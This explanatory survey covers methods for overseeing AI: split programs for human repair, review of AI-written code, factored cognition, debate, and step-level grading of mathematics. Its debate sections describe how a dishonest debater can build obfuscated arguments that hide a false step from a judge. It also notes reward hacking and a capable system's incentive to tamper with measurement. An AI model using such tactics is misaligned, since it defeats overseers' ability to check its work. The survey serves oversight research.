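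Competitive programming consists of short puzzles with exact rules. A contestant writes a program, and an automatic judge runs it on hidden tests whose answers are known. In the study, GPT-4 wrote the programs, and people repaired the ones that failed. Each repaired program can serve as a label. Finding the fault in someone else's program can take over an hour, but the tests check a repair in seconds.

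### A measure of how much a split helps

To split a program, a model rewrites it as several functions, which are named blocks of code that each do one job. Wen and colleagues define the assistive value $\eta$ of a split program $A_d$ as

$$\eta(A_d) = \int_0^T \text{eval}(A_d^t)\, dt$$

Here $A_d^t$ is the program after a person has worked on it for time $t$, $\text{eval}$ is the share of tests it passes, and $T$ is the total time. A split scores well if people can raise the share of passed tests early.

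Suppose a program with two faults passes 40% of its tests, and a programmer has 30 minutes. With split A, she finds one fault after 20 minutes, which raises the share to 70%, and the other after 28. With split B, she finds them after 5 and 12 minutes. Then

$$\eta_A = 0.4 \times 20 + 0.7 \times 8 + 1 \times 2 = 15.6$$

$$\eta_B = 0.4 \times 5 + 0.7 \times 7 + 1 \times 18 = 24.9$$

Dividing by 30 gives the average share of tests passed over the half hour, which is 52% for A and 83% for B. Both splits end in a perfect program, so they would score the same if only the final result were measured.

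A weakness of the measure is that a split can score well even if the program never works fully. If a third split lets her reach 90% after four minutes but keeps her from ever finding the last fault, its value is $0.4 \times 4 + 0.9 \times 26 = 25.0$, slightly more than B's. Wen and colleagues therefore also report how many programs ended up passing every test.

### Learning from records of repairs

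The researchers had three language models produce five different splits of each training program. They rejected nearly every split that changed the program's output on the tests, so that differences in how much the splits helped would come from the repair and not from a better starting point. Programmers then repaired the split programs while the system recorded their progress, and afterwards described in writing how the split had helped or hindered them.

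From these records the researchers picked pairs of splits in which one had a much higher value than the other and the written comments explained why. Five pairs were enough. The researchers did not retrain GPT-4 but put the pairs into its instructions as worked examples, for three jobs:

1. As a critic, the model reads a split program and predicts what a person repairing it would complain about.
2. As a refiner, it rewrites the split to meet the complaint.
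3. As a ranker, it compares two splits and picks the one that it expects to have the higher assistive value.

One example is a puzzle about two pirates who take coins from numbered chests. In the weaker split, one function prepared the list of chests and another made a single move. According to the critique, these divisions followed the code's syntax rather than its logic. They left the conditions under which the game can never finish inside the main calculation. The better split put those conditions in a separate function, so a programmer could quickly see that the conditions were correct and that the fault must be in the calculation.

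People can sometimes spot a mistake from the names of the parts alone. In a test problem about opening and closing doors, the model's split had a function for toggling all the doors, which called another for toggling a single door. A reader could tell from these names that the program treated each door independently, whereas in the puzzle the doors affect one another.

Wen and colleagues compared the learned splits with a fixed rule that moved every loop and if-statement into its own function. The rule produced more and simpler functions than the learned method but helped people less. Both methods included written descriptions of the functions, so having descriptions does not alone explain why the learned splits helped more.

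### What people gained

The researchers recruited 30 Python programmers, mainly college students, who worked for 177 hours in total. Eleven were experts, including six medallists from national or international programming olympiads. The other 19 could solve medium-level practice problems but rarely hard ones. The test set was 30 problems on which GPT-4's program had failed at least one test. The researchers assigned problems at random, and nobody repaired the same problem twice.

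| | Non-experts | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Fully correct repairs, original program | 30.0% | 56.7% |
| Fully correct repairs, learned split | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Gain in speed | 3.3 times | 2.4 times |

On 30 problems, these percentages amount to ten more correct repairs for each group. Non-experts repaired 19 programs with the learned splits, two more than experts repaired without them. The gain in speed is based on the time people needed to reach the same quality. Non-experts took 40 minutes to get the programs to pass an average of 68% of tests when they worked on the originals, and 12 minutes when they worked on the splits.

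The exact times deserve some caution. The instructions let people stop once they had spent more than 30 minutes on a problem, yet the paper reports repair times of over an hour. If some people stopped and others continued, the later part of the comparison may be based on the more persistent ones.

GPT-4's splits helped much less when GPT-4 made the repairs itself, raising its share of fully correct programs from 18.3% to 21.7% on one of the two problem collections. A model can therefore make its work easier for people to correct even when it cannot correct the work itself.

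The benefit came almost entirely from hard problems. Splitting the program made little difference where non-experts needed less than 25 minutes for the original, but the improvement was large where they needed more than 40. Part of this contrast may be an artefact, because a problem can land in the hard group when one person does unusually badly on it, and the next person would then probably do better with or without a split. But it is plausible that splitting a program helps little when people can already follow it.

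Programmers could not predict which splits would make a program easier to repair. When three programmers compared two splits of a program and voted, their choice agreed with the measured assistive value 49.5% of the time, no better than chance. A standard formula for code complexity agreed with it 48.4% of the time. GPT-4 chose correctly 66.7% of the time without examples and 78.1% with them.

Asking people which of two splits they prefer is an easy way to collect labels for training a model to split tasks, but those labels would have been worthless here. The informative labels came from timing people while they did the work, so each one required a whole repair session. People's opinions were more useful after the repair, when labellers rated the learned splits as the most helpful, in line with the measurements.

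### Where the experiment differs from ordinary programming

The programs were short, typically a few dozen lines, so a person could still read the whole program after seeing the parts. In a large project, the parts may be too long to read, and much of the difficulty comes from how a change affects code elsewhere.

Labellers could also use the hidden tests to check whether they had finished, since they could submit a repair at any time and see how many tests it passed. Reviewers of ordinary software have no such score, and a program that passes every available test can still be wrong. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that they did not try their method on programs with subtle errors that people tend to overlook.

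Finally, GPT-4 had written each program before anyone split it, so the experiment concerns how to present finished work to an overseer. It does not test whether people can guide a model through the parts while it is still working, as they would have to with software agents that work for hours or days. When the researchers asked GPT-4 to write separate functions from the start, it solved slightly fewer problems (16.7% instead of 18.3%).

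### How long people take to review AI-written code

In most companies, a developer's proposed change to the shared code goes through code review, in which a colleague reads it before it is added. AI has made this harder. *Integrating AI Coding Agents Into Scientific Research* (2026) reports the impression of scientists who use these agents that an agent can write thousands of lines in minutes, and that a person may then need days or weeks to become convinced the code is correct.

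Meta's records show that code review is not keeping up with the amount of code being written. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) reports that the average change more than doubled in length within a year (up 105.9%) and that each developer submitted 51% more changes. Together, these increases mean roughly three times as much code per developer. Meanwhile, the share of changes reviewed within 24 hours fell. Meta responded by letting an automatic system approve changes it predicts are low-risk, many of them with no human reviewer. Those changes caused production incidents at a fiftieth of the rate of other changes, but the system had picked them for their low risk, so the comparison does not show that it reviews as well as a person.

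Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026), in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, surveyed 2,590 developers at a large software company. Of those who could compare, 56% found it harder to keep up with reviews than before AI-assisted coding and 22% found it easier. Developers who used AI to help with reviewing did not report less difficulty keeping up than those who didn't, although most respondents believed that it made their reviews faster and better. These results are developers' impressions of their workload, not measured review times.

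Direct measurements are scarcer, and most show modest effects. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) examined 278,790 review conversations and found that human reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds of discussion on AI-generated code than on human-written code. In *Echoes of AI* (2025), a controlled trial, developers extended programs that other people had written, some with AI help and some without. The most likely result was a small disadvantage for the AI-assisted code, but the uncertainty was wide.

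Some of the extra time may come from suspicion of AI rather than from the code itself. *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto et al., 2026) tracked the eyes of 32 practitioners as they reviewed short files, parts of which were labelled as AI-written although people had written all of the code. Participants looked at labelled code for up to 60% longer, but their eye movements did not suggest that they read it more thoroughly. The researchers had planted faults in the files but did not count how many the participants found, so it is unknown whether the extra time helped them find more.

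The time a change waits before it enters the shared code is easy to find in public records, but it is a poor measure of how long people spend judging the change, because a change that nobody reads can go in very quickly. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) reports that projects accepted agents' changes faster than people's in every month studied, and reviewed fewer of them. Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, found that most AI-generated changes in their data got no review.

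### Whether splitting helps with real changes

None of these studies timed people on the same AI-written change with and without a learned split, so the threefold gain in speed has only been shown on puzzles. The closest experiment on real software is in *CG-Diff* (Gyawali, Hayatpur and Polikarpova, 2026). Review tools normally show a change file by file, but *CG-Diff* groups it by which functions call which others, so that a reviewer sees a function next to the ones it depends on. In 15 changes the researchers inspected by hand, about half of the functions a reader needed to understand another function were in a different file.

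Seven programmers each reviewed one change in the new layout and one in the usual one. They found it easier to get an overview and move around in the new layout. But a function that several others call appears in several groups, and one participant could not tell whether the code itself was repetitive or the tool was repeating it. Another felt that changes outside any function had gone missing. Each review had a fixed 25-minute slot, and the researchers did not measure any time savings.

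Another approach is to have the AI propose small changes from the start. At Bloomberg, the system in *Pomona* (2026) proposed 39 changes, and the team accepted 32, 25 of them without discussion beyond the mandatory review. The changes may have been easy to review, but there was no comparison with larger ones, and reviewers can also approve a change without discussion because they haven't checked it carefully. In the survey by Newman and colleagues, 18% of respondents had used or seen a rule that blocks changes above a certain size, and 11% counted it among the two most helpful measures. More respondents chose an expectation that authors check their own work first (27%), but more had also used or seen it (41%).

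Extra material can take reviewers more time than it saves. In a randomised trial in *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (2025), reviewers who were shown AI-written fixes for the problems they had raised spent 5.5% longer looking at each change. Engineers said they felt obliged to check the fixes too. The slowdown went away when the company showed the fixes to the code's authors and collapsed them for reviewers. A careful overseer of a split program likewise has to verify every function name and description.

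Splitting a task in a way that nobody has tested on people can also lower accuracy. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026), a model divided each question into about nine parts and passed the parts it was unsure of to people without specialist training. Accuracy rose by 25 percentage points on questions about long stories but fell by 41.7 points on graduate-level science questions. The individual figures are rough because the study used only 122 questions across eight collections.

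Splitting the task did not improve results on the three collections that tested whether people could detect deception. For a conversation in which an AI might be deceiving someone about gardening, the model produced subtasks about gardening, but none about whether the AI was behaving suspiciously. Such a split would score lower on assistive value only if the tests covered the deception. In the programming study, exposing a fault that the tests did not check for did not raise a split's score.

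## Reasoning split among people who each see one piece

The programmers who repaired split programs could read the whole program, and the labellers who summarised passages knew they were working on a novel. A more ambitious kind of splitting gives each person one short question without telling them what the answer is for. According to the factored cognition hypothesis, people could do hard reasoning in this way, through many short, mostly independent pieces of work.

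The pieces have to be self-contained, so that someone who knows nothing about the larger task can do them. If the task is a hard physics problem, a person who has never seen the problem, and may not even know that it concerns physics, should be able to answer each question it is split into. In ordinary teamwork, by contrast, an engineer who designs a battery for an electric car knows that it will go into a car, and can ask the person designing the motor how much power the motor needs.

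The hypothesis matters for training AI because developers can collect thousands of examples of what a person does in ten minutes, but very few of what a person does in ten years. Iterated amplification, for instance, relies on people being able to split hard questions into easy ones. If they can't, developers who train only on short pieces of work will get weaker models than competitors who train on final results.

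### Programming in ten-minute turns

Ought, a non-profit research organisation, tested the idea on people. Between September and November 2018 it ran a programming relay, which Buck Shlegeris had suggested. The tasks came from Project Euler, a website of mathematical puzzles that people solve by writing programs. The first player had ten minutes with a puzzle, a shared document for notes and a code editor. The next player took over the notes and the code for another ten minutes, and so on until somebody found the right answer, which the website could confirm.

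The 103 programmers spent 48 hours on 40 puzzles and solved four. Ought expected that one of these players working alone would need 20 to 90 minutes per puzzle. At 90 minutes each, 48 hours would have been enough for 32 puzzles. This comparison is crude because Ought had no group of people working alone, and only 25 of the puzzles had more than five players. Some of the others might have needed just a few more turns.

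Players spent much of their time catching up. One remembers opening ten-page documents with no clear next step, and sometimes needing the full ten minutes to read what others had tried. The same player made the most progress when somebody had left a self-contained task, such as writing a fast test for whether a number is prime. The longest relay involved 41 people and almost seven hours of work. It probably failed because of a mistake in a single line of code, which nobody could find in ten minutes.

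Ought concluded only that a relay of inexperienced players is probably less efficient than the usual way of working, and that players might improve with practice. Ben Goldhaber, who led the work, later said the project revealed little about factored cognition in general, because the team could not tell whether to blame the puzzles, the players or the software.

The relay also differed from what the hypothesis describes. Every player saw the whole puzzle and had to absorb the earlier work, whereas in factored cognition people would see only their own question. The relay does suggest that dividing work into self-contained questions takes deliberate effort. Programmers with ten minutes seldom split the remaining work into separate jobs, although it helped when they did.

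### Judging an argument one step at a time

A later experiment, described in *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (Ought, 2020), used a proper tree of questions. An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it, such as that the film takes a progressive stance on gender relations. Some claims were true and others false, and the expert had to be at least 90% sure which. The expert supported each claim with subclaims, and each subclaim with short quotations from the review. A second expert added quotations meant to undermine the argument.

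Judges who had not read the review each evaluated one step at a time. Some saw the main claim and its subclaims, and estimated how likely the claim was to be true if all the subclaims were. Others saw a single subclaim with its quotations, and estimated how likely the subclaim was to be true. At least four people judged each step, and an argument passed only if every step passed. For comparison, other judges saw the main claim alone, or the main claim with quotations but no subclaims.

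| What the judges saw | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim alone | 2 of 25 | 0 of 26 | 55% |
| Claim and quotations | 9 of 25 | 2 of 26 | 65% |
| Subclaims and quotations, in separate steps | 10 of 24 | 1 of 25 | 69% |

These figures overstate how well the method works, because the researchers chose its settings after seeing the data. The settings were which judge to listen to at each step (the most sceptical one, say, or the middle one) and how high that judge's estimate had to be. The researchers chose them separately for each row of the table, to accept as many true claims as possible while keeping more than 80% of the accepted claims true. With two other settings, the full trees were 59% and 55% accurate, while rejecting every claim would have been 51% accurate.

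The extra level of subclaims may not have helped. The full trees took about 32 judgements each, compared with seven for a claim with quotations, and gained four percentage points, which could be due to chance. Splitting didn't save time either, since a review of about 5,000 characters takes only a few minutes to read. Ought used short texts to test a method it hoped would eventually work on whole collections of books.

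Some false claims got through because the evidence against them was spread across the review. One claim was that a film featured a group of high-school activists. The supporting quotations called the characters "rich kids" and "slumming brats", which sounds like teenagers. Anyone who read the whole review would have learned that one of them had graduated from college, but the second expert could not fit enough context into a 200-character quotation. In other cases the subclaims looked relevant but left a gap in the argument, and no quotation could show that something was missing.

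True claims failed for a similar reason. A review can spend two paragraphs on scenes that make a film sound innovative without calling it innovative, so the impression comes from the paragraphs together and not from any single sentence. The book summaries lost faint themes in the same way.

Ought concluded that judges working step by step can tell some good arguments from bad ones, but disagreed too much for the method to be reliable. It proposed larger trees and rebuttals in the form of arguments. Larger trees would make each step simpler, but if every step has to pass, more true claims would fail. If judges pass a sound step 95% of the time, an argument of four sound steps passes 81% of the time and one of sixty passes 5% of the time.

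The researchers acknowledged other reasons for caution. Ought's own employees wrote the claims, under instructions to pick ones that would suit a tree of this size. The results may therefore be weak evidence about claims that people would want to check.

### Supervising the method when the result is years away

Ought continued to defend splitting, partly because some tasks have no better alternative. In a 2022 essay, Ought distinguishes systems trained on final results from systems built out of steps that people understand and supervise directly. The essay's main examples of work that needs the second approach are forecasts over years or decades, government policy and theoretical research, where collecting data on outcomes ranges from expensive to impossible.

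According to the same argument, if developers train only on outcomes, AI will become good at tasks that give quick feedback, such as keeping people watching videos or persuading them in a short conversation. It will be worse at judging the long-term effects of a vaccine programme. People who need help with slow, important decisions would then have powerful systems that are mainly good at other things. Training on outcomes also gives a capable system a reason to tamper with the measurement.

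The alternative is to judge whether the work was done properly. Suppose someone wants to know whether iron supplements would help them. An assistant could first clarify what benefit the person hopes for, then search for studies and check whether each one addresses the question, has participants who resemble this person, and assigned treatments at random. It would discard the studies that fail and summarise the rest. A person can check any of these steps today, without taking iron for a year to find out whether it helps.

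This would let people assign labels without waiting for the outcome. But they would be judging whether the method is sound, and they need some reason to trust it. Ought gives the example of the James Webb Space Telescope, which engineers expected to work because they understood its parts and the plan for deploying them. They understood these partly because earlier engineers had built instruments and seen which ones failed. Forecasters who look 30 years ahead have far fewer finished cases to learn from, so a step can look reasonable to every expert and still be unreliable.

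The essay acknowledges that in image recognition and language processing, systems trained as a whole on final results outperformed systems that people had carefully assembled from separate parts. Developers can nearly always improve a particular score by adjusting all the parts together, but after enough adjustment the parts no longer have a meaning that a person can check. The essay also says that the central difficulty, reducing a long task to short ones that make sense independently, is unsolved.

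### One part that will not split

The alignment researcher John Wentworth doubts that people can split reasoning this way in general. In what he called a deliberately one-sided rant in 2022, he likened the method, a tree of people who each work for a few minutes and delegate the rest, to an infinite bureaucracy. In his view, real bureaucracies work badly even though most of the people in them are trying to help. Coordinating people is hard, and so is explaining something to a person who lacks the background. Each person may also pass on the answers they find most convincing, so a persuasive mistake can travel from the bottom of the tree to the top.

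One of his examples is a business owner who draws up a contract with a lawyer. The owner knows what the business needs and the lawyer knows the law, but an owner who was also an expert in contracts would usually write a better one. He thinks people have not fixed this, despite having had centuries and strong financial reasons to do so. Another participant in the discussion described engineering teams of about ten people, in which the best solution to a problem with a laser was sometimes to change an algorithm, which only someone who understood both would notice. He expected that replacing the ten people with a hundred who each spent a tenth of the time would ruin the project.

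Factored cognition doesn't need every problem in the world to split, but it does need every essential part of the problem at hand to split. Suppose people can split 98% of subproblems successfully and a research project contains 200 of them. If the failures are independent, the chance that the project contains no exception is

$$0.98^{200} \approx 0.018$$

or just under 2%. On this argument, successful examples of splitting are weak evidence, because one subproblem that people cannot split without losing something crucial is enough to spoil the project.

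Several people replied that companies split work all the time, and that large groups achieve things no individual could. One noted that among start-ups funded by Y Combinator, those that sold for more tended to have more employees. Wentworth answered that success may lead companies to hire, and that Instagram had 13 employees when Facebook bought it for a billion dollars. He agreed that some problems split well, as assembly lines show, but disputed that a group can succeed when no member does a large share of the thinking.

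Companies are poor evidence for factored cognition because their employees stay for years, learn what the product is for and talk to one another constantly. Someone given ten minutes to answer a question without context can do none of this. Competitive markets are a closer comparison, since a baker can buy flour without knowing anything about wheat. But in a market, a bad division of labour loses customers, and people judging a 30-year forecast have no such outcome to rely on.

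Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, argued that the comparison with human organisations is misleading because copies of one AI would have fewer conflicting interests than colleagues do. Developers could also put great effort into designing how the copies work together, because every copy would follow the one design. Wentworth accepted the second point but thought researchers should then make that design the centre of their proposals and test it on people. He was less impressed by the first, since he had worked at start-ups of about 20 people who shared the same goals and still struggled to coordinate.

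Both sides have used the relay as evidence. Wentworth saw it as the failure anyone with experience of companies would expect. Shah had predicted before any relay took place that ten-minute turns would slow work on one difficult puzzle by a factor of more than fifty. He was more optimistic about half-hour turns. In his view, the failure shows that ten minutes is too short for problems of that size.

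The contract example is also a weaker objection to splitting than it seems. Splitting produces a worse contract than one person who knew everything would write, but such people are rare, and most owners get a better contract with a lawyer than without one. An overseer who meets a subproblem that can't be split can also pay one expert to spend 30 hours on it. This makes the scheme more expensive, but it still works unless such subproblems are common or too hard for any one person. Even sceptics of splitting grant that mathematics may contain fewer of them than work that involves the physical world, because mathematicians can state exactly what each part must establish.

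### Following one branch of an argument

Even when a task splits well, checking every part can take longer than checking the whole. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate as a way to avoid this. Two AIs argue about an answer, and a human judge decides which is right. When one AI supports its answer with several subclaims, the other picks the subclaim it considers wrong, and they then argue about that subclaim.

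If each claim depends on three subclaims and there are five levels below the main claim, the tree has $3^5 = 243$ leaf tasks. Judging all of them at ten minutes each takes more than 40 hours. A debate follows one subclaim per level, so it takes 50 minutes even if the judge spends ten minutes on every level. With ten levels, the tree has 59,049 leaves and a debate follows ten subclaims.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from code review. One AI has written a large change to a program, and the other claims that a certain function returns the wrong value for a certain input. The first AI traces what the function does with that input. The second objects to one step, where the function calls a library (ready-made code that the program relies on). The first cites the library's documentation, and the second replies that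 the company runs a different version. The judge can now settle the dispute by looking up which version the company runs, without understanding the rest of the change.

Beth Barnes, who studied debate at OpenAI, compared amplification and debate in an interview with AXRP (2021), a podcast about AI safety research. In amplification, a model hands out subtasks and builds an answer from the results. In debate, two models each propose an answer, such as where to travel, and criticise the other's proposal. Both rely on the same kind of tree, but a debate leaves most of it unexplored.

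Debate reduces judging time but not outcome delay, since neither AI can lead the judge to a fact that doesn't exist yet.

Tests with people give debate some support. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, asked non-experts to choose between a true and a false statement about little-known technologies. They then read a debate in which two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each had three turns of up to 100 words. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it. In a comparison condition, people questioned a single AI that argued for one of the statements, and their accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%. Even after a debate, people were wrong more than 40% of the time, so their judgments would make poor labels.

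AI judges did not benefit as consistently. In one setting, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though that fall could be due to chance. According to Carro and colleagues, earlier experiments also had mixed results, and debate helped most when the debaters could see a text that the judge could not. They also cite a 2026 experiment by Zachary Kenton and others in which training with debate reduced reward hacking, compared with ordinary training on an AI's judgements.

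Debates this short don't test the method's main promise, that a judge can trust a huge argument after examining a small part of it.

### Flaws that nobody can find

That promise depends on the opponent knowing where the mistake is. Suppose the main claim is false because exactly one of the 243 leaves is false. An opponent who knows which leaf is false will lead the judge straight to it, while one who has to guess at every level will reach it, on average, once in 243 debates.

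Barnes and Christiano found that a dishonest debater can create this situation deliberately. In work published in 2020, they ran debates about physics questions with people as both debaters and judge. They had already dealt with several simpler tricks. For instance, a debater might use a vague word early on and choose its meaning later, when it was clear which meaning would help. They responded by letting the opponent question a copy of the AI that had made the statement. The copy would have no access to the rest of the debate. With human debaters, a teammate who had seen only the earlier part of the debate stood in for the copy.

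They had no remedy for obfuscated arguments, which are arguments for a false conclusion in which both debaters know that something is wrong but neither can tell where. One way to build such an argument uses only logic. To defend a false claim $F$, the dishonest debater chooses a statement $A$ that is as likely to be true as false, and asserts two things:

1. $A$ is true.
2. If $A$ is true, then $F$ is true.

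Exactly one of these two assertions is false, the first if $A$ is false and the second if $A$ is true. An opponent who doesn't know whether $A$ is true cannot tell which to attack. The dishonest debater can defend each assertion in the same way, with further uncertain statements. After ten rounds there are 1,024 steps, one of which is false, and each looks about 99.9% likely to be true.

Large numbers are a more natural example. A computer can quickly show that a number with hundreds of digits is not prime, although finding its factors may be hopeless. A dishonest debater claims that the number is prime because it has no factor below some value and none above it. The opponent is certain that one of these claims is false, but would have to factor the number to know which.

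A judge would find the number argument suspicious because it replaces an easy question with a hard one. The physics arguments were harder to spot. Barnes and Christiano could construct obfuscated arguments for all the physics questions they had been studying, and they saw no feature that reliably separated these from honest arguments. Honest arguments can also be long and depend on many steps, and a dishonest opponent can always insist that they contain an error.

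Random checks don't help much either. If an argument has 1,000 steps and one flaw, a judge who checks 20 steps at random finds the flaw

$$\frac{20}{1000} = 2\%$$

of the time, and needs to check 500 for an even chance. If the conclusion is wrong only when at least 100 of the steps are wrong, the same 20 checks find at least one bad step about 88% of the time. Barnes and Christiano concluded that debate can verify an argument if it is small, or if it can survive a fair number of mistakes. They thought that many important decisions have no justification of either kind.

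The same problem affects iterated amplification. A person may split a question into subquestions that the model cannot answer, and the resulting tree of questions can look just like a good one until somebody checks all of it.

One solution is to have the debater write out the entire argument in advance, in terms a person can judge. In the code example, the AI would document why every piece of the program works, answering any plausible criticism before it is raised. This prevents obfuscation, but it limits debate to arguments short enough for the AI to write down in full.

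### Rewarding good estimates instead of finding the flaw

In 2025, Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras introduced prover-estimator debate, in which the opponent no longer has to find the flaw. The prover, Alice, splits a claim into subclaims. The estimator, Bob, states how likely each combination of true and false subclaims is. Alice then picks a subclaim and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high or too low. They repeat these steps on the subclaim she picked, and so on, until a person judges the last one. Alice gains only if she is right about the direction of Bob's error, and she gains more for a larger error.

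Suppose Alice supports a false claim with ten subclaims. One of them is false, but neither debater knows which. Bob can give each subclaim a probability of 90% and still say that the main claim is false, because he is sure that the ten are not all true. If Alice now picks a subclaim, says that 90% is too low and sends it to the human judge, she gains 0.1 when it is true and loses 0.9 when it is false. On average she gets

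$$0.9 \times 0.1 - 0.1 \times 0.9 = 0$$

In an ordinary debate, Bob would have had to choose a subclaim to attack, and Alice would have won nine times out of ten.

If Alice knows where the flaw is, she can pick a true subclaim every time and collect 0.1, so Bob needs better estimates. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that for any fixed strategy of Alice's, there is a Bob who needs only moderately more computation than she does and whose estimates she cannot, on average, tell from the truth. The increase is moderate only if each claim has few subclaims, because the bound on Bob's computation includes a factor of $2^{3q}$ for $q$ subclaims, which is 512 for three and about a billion for ten.

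The proof shows that a good estimator exists, but not that training will find it. It constructs Bob using the true answers, which nobody has in practice. The guarantee against a dishonest Alice holds only on average over many questions, so she might still get away with a particular false claim. The proof also assumes the final human judgement is correct, and the researchers list systematic human errors among the remaining problems.

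For an honest Alice to win, two more conditions must hold. She must be able to answer every subclaim that her argument uses, and the argument must be stable. An argument is $\rho$-stable if, whenever each subclaim has at most a probability $\epsilon$ of being changed from its correct answer,

$$P(\text{the conclusion changes}) \leq \rho\,\epsilon$$

A small $\rho$ means that small doubts about the parts cause only small doubts about the whole. Suppose two-thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, and the claim is that a majority do. A quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong to overturn the claim, so $\rho = 4$ however many studies there are. If the conclusion instead depends on 100 steps all being right, a 1% chance of error in each step can be enough to overturn it every time, so $\rho = 100$.

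The protocol may reject a correct argument that is unstable, because it cannot distinguish it from an obfuscated one. Rejecting such arguments is safe, but it excludes many useful ones. A faulty definition of stability in an earlier version of the paper led to an error in the main theorem. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and corrected the error before joining as co-authors.

Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, replaced the protocol with a simpler one. Bob looks at how Alice's conclusion depends on her subclaims. If it is too sensitive to errors in a few of them, she loses at once. Otherwise he picks a subclaim at random, with a higher chance for those that matter more, and the debate continues there. He doesn't need to know which subclaims are false. If Alice's main claim is false, each choice has at least a $1/\rho$ chance of landing on another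 false claim, so over $d$ levels

$$P(\text{Alice is caught}) \geq \frac{1}{\rho^{d}}$$

This holds for every individual question, and honesty is each debater's best strategy whatever the other does.

Even when the saving is enormous, a lot of work can remain. If every claim rests on a majority of 99 papers, two-thirds of which support it, a tree with five levels has about 9.5 billion leaves. One run of the debate has at least a 1 in $4^5 = 1{,}024$ chance of catching a false claim. For a 95% chance of catching it, the developers may need about 3,000 runs, and each run can end with a person judging a leaf.

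When every subclaim has to be true, the protocol can be no better at catching Alice than picking a leaf at random. With three subclaims per claim and five levels, for example, $\rho$ is 3 and the chance of catching her can be as low as 1 in 243. Li and colleagues also prove that no other protocol can do substantially better if it can use human judgement only by asking questions and receiving answers. A path of five steps is enough only if the opponent has some other way to find the flaw.

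Neither paper includes an experiment, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave adapting their protocol for training language models to future work. They also suggest requiring debaters to supply computer-checkable proofs for any mathematical subclaim, and using prover-estimator debate for claims that rest on many uncertain pieces of evidence.

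## Mathematics: grading each step and checking each lemma

A written solution to a mathematics problem already comes in parts, because each line should follow from the lines before it. In the early 2020s, developers used this structure by paying people to grade solutions one line at a time. More recently, AI systems have written long proofs as collections of lemmas (small theorems that help prove a bigger one), and a computer program has checked every lemma. A proof is already right or wrong when someone writes it, so there is no outcome delay, and splitting can save only judging time.

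### Grading each step

The easiest way to label a solution is to check whether its final answer matches the answer key, which is called outcome supervision. Under this scheme, a pupil who simplifies 16/64 by crossing out both sixes gets full marks, because 1/4 is correct even though the method is invalid. A solution with nine correct steps and a mistake in the tenth gets the same label as one that is wrong throughout. Process supervision labels each step separately. Ought favoured it for work whose results arrive too late to train on.

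Developers use these labels to train a step-level reward model, often called a process reward model:

1. A language model writes solutions, with one step to a line.
2. A person reads each solution from the top and marks every step as right or wrong, usually stopping at the first mistake.
3. The reward model, which is also a language model, learns to predict the mark for a step from the problem and the solution so far.

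The trained reward model gives each step $i$ a probability $p_i$ of being right. A common way to score the whole solution is to multiply them:

$$\text{score} = p_1 \times p_2 \times \cdots \times p_n$$

A ten-step solution scores 0.82 if every step is at 0.98, but 0.27 if nine steps are at 0.99 and one is at 0.3. A developer can have a model write many solutions and keep the one with the highest score. The step scores can also serve as rewards in reinforcement learning, so that training discourages the faulty step and not the sound ones before it.

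People who judge a solution without an answer key have to read it anyway, so marking the first bad step adds little work. When there is an answer key, as in school mathematics, a computer can produce outcome labels without anyone reading the solution. Step labels then take more human time than outcome labels, so they are worth collecting only if the model learns more from them.

### Two experiments with different results

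In the first large comparison, grading each step made final answers little more accurate than grading only the final answer. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues at DeepMind (2022) used word problems for primary-school pupils and collected roughly 10,000 step labels. The final answer was wrong in 14.1% of cases when a step-level reward model picked the solutions, and in 14.8% when a reward model trained only on final answers picked them.

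The quality of the reasoning depended more on the training. Uesato and colleagues had people look for mistakes in solutions that ended in the right answer. They found at least one mistake in 19.8% of such solutions from a model trained by reinforcement learning on final answers alone, and in 11.4% of those from a model trained to imitate complete human solutions, although the two models were about equally accurate. But using either reward model to choose among many solutions brought the figure below 5%. The outcome-trained reward model had apparently learned to recognise good steps by itself, perhaps because recognising them is simpler than working out the answer when the problems are easy.

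A year later, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI (2023) reported a clear advantage for step labels in *Let's Verify Step by Step*. They used problems from secondary-school mathematics competitions and collected 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. For each of 500 test problems, a model wrote 1,860 solutions, and each method picked one.

| How the solution was picked | Problems solved |
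|---|---|
| Step-level reward model | 78.2% |
| Outcome-trained reward model | 72.4% |
| Most common final answer | 69.6% |

Lightman and colleagues attribute the difference from the earlier result mainly to having about eighty times as many labels. They ran a smaller experiment in which their best reward model replaced the human labellers, so that both methods could train on the same solutions. A few step labels worked about as well as many outcome labels, and the advantage of step labels grew with the number of labelled solutions. The problems were also harder and the model stronger than in the earlier work. A long solution has more places where a mistake can occur, so marking the first one gives the reward model more information.

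The researchers also saved labour by mostly showing labellers solutions that the current reward model rated highly but that had the wrong answer. They estimate that this made each label worth about 2.6 ordinary ones. One limit is that they used the reward model only to pick among finished solutions. They did not train the solver against it, which would have risked reward hacking.

### Replacing the labellers

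Developers soon found a way to score steps without people. In *Math-Shepherd*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) stop a solution after a given step and have a model finish it several times. If $k$ of $N$ continuations reach the right answer, the step scores

$$\hat{q} = \frac{k}{N}$$

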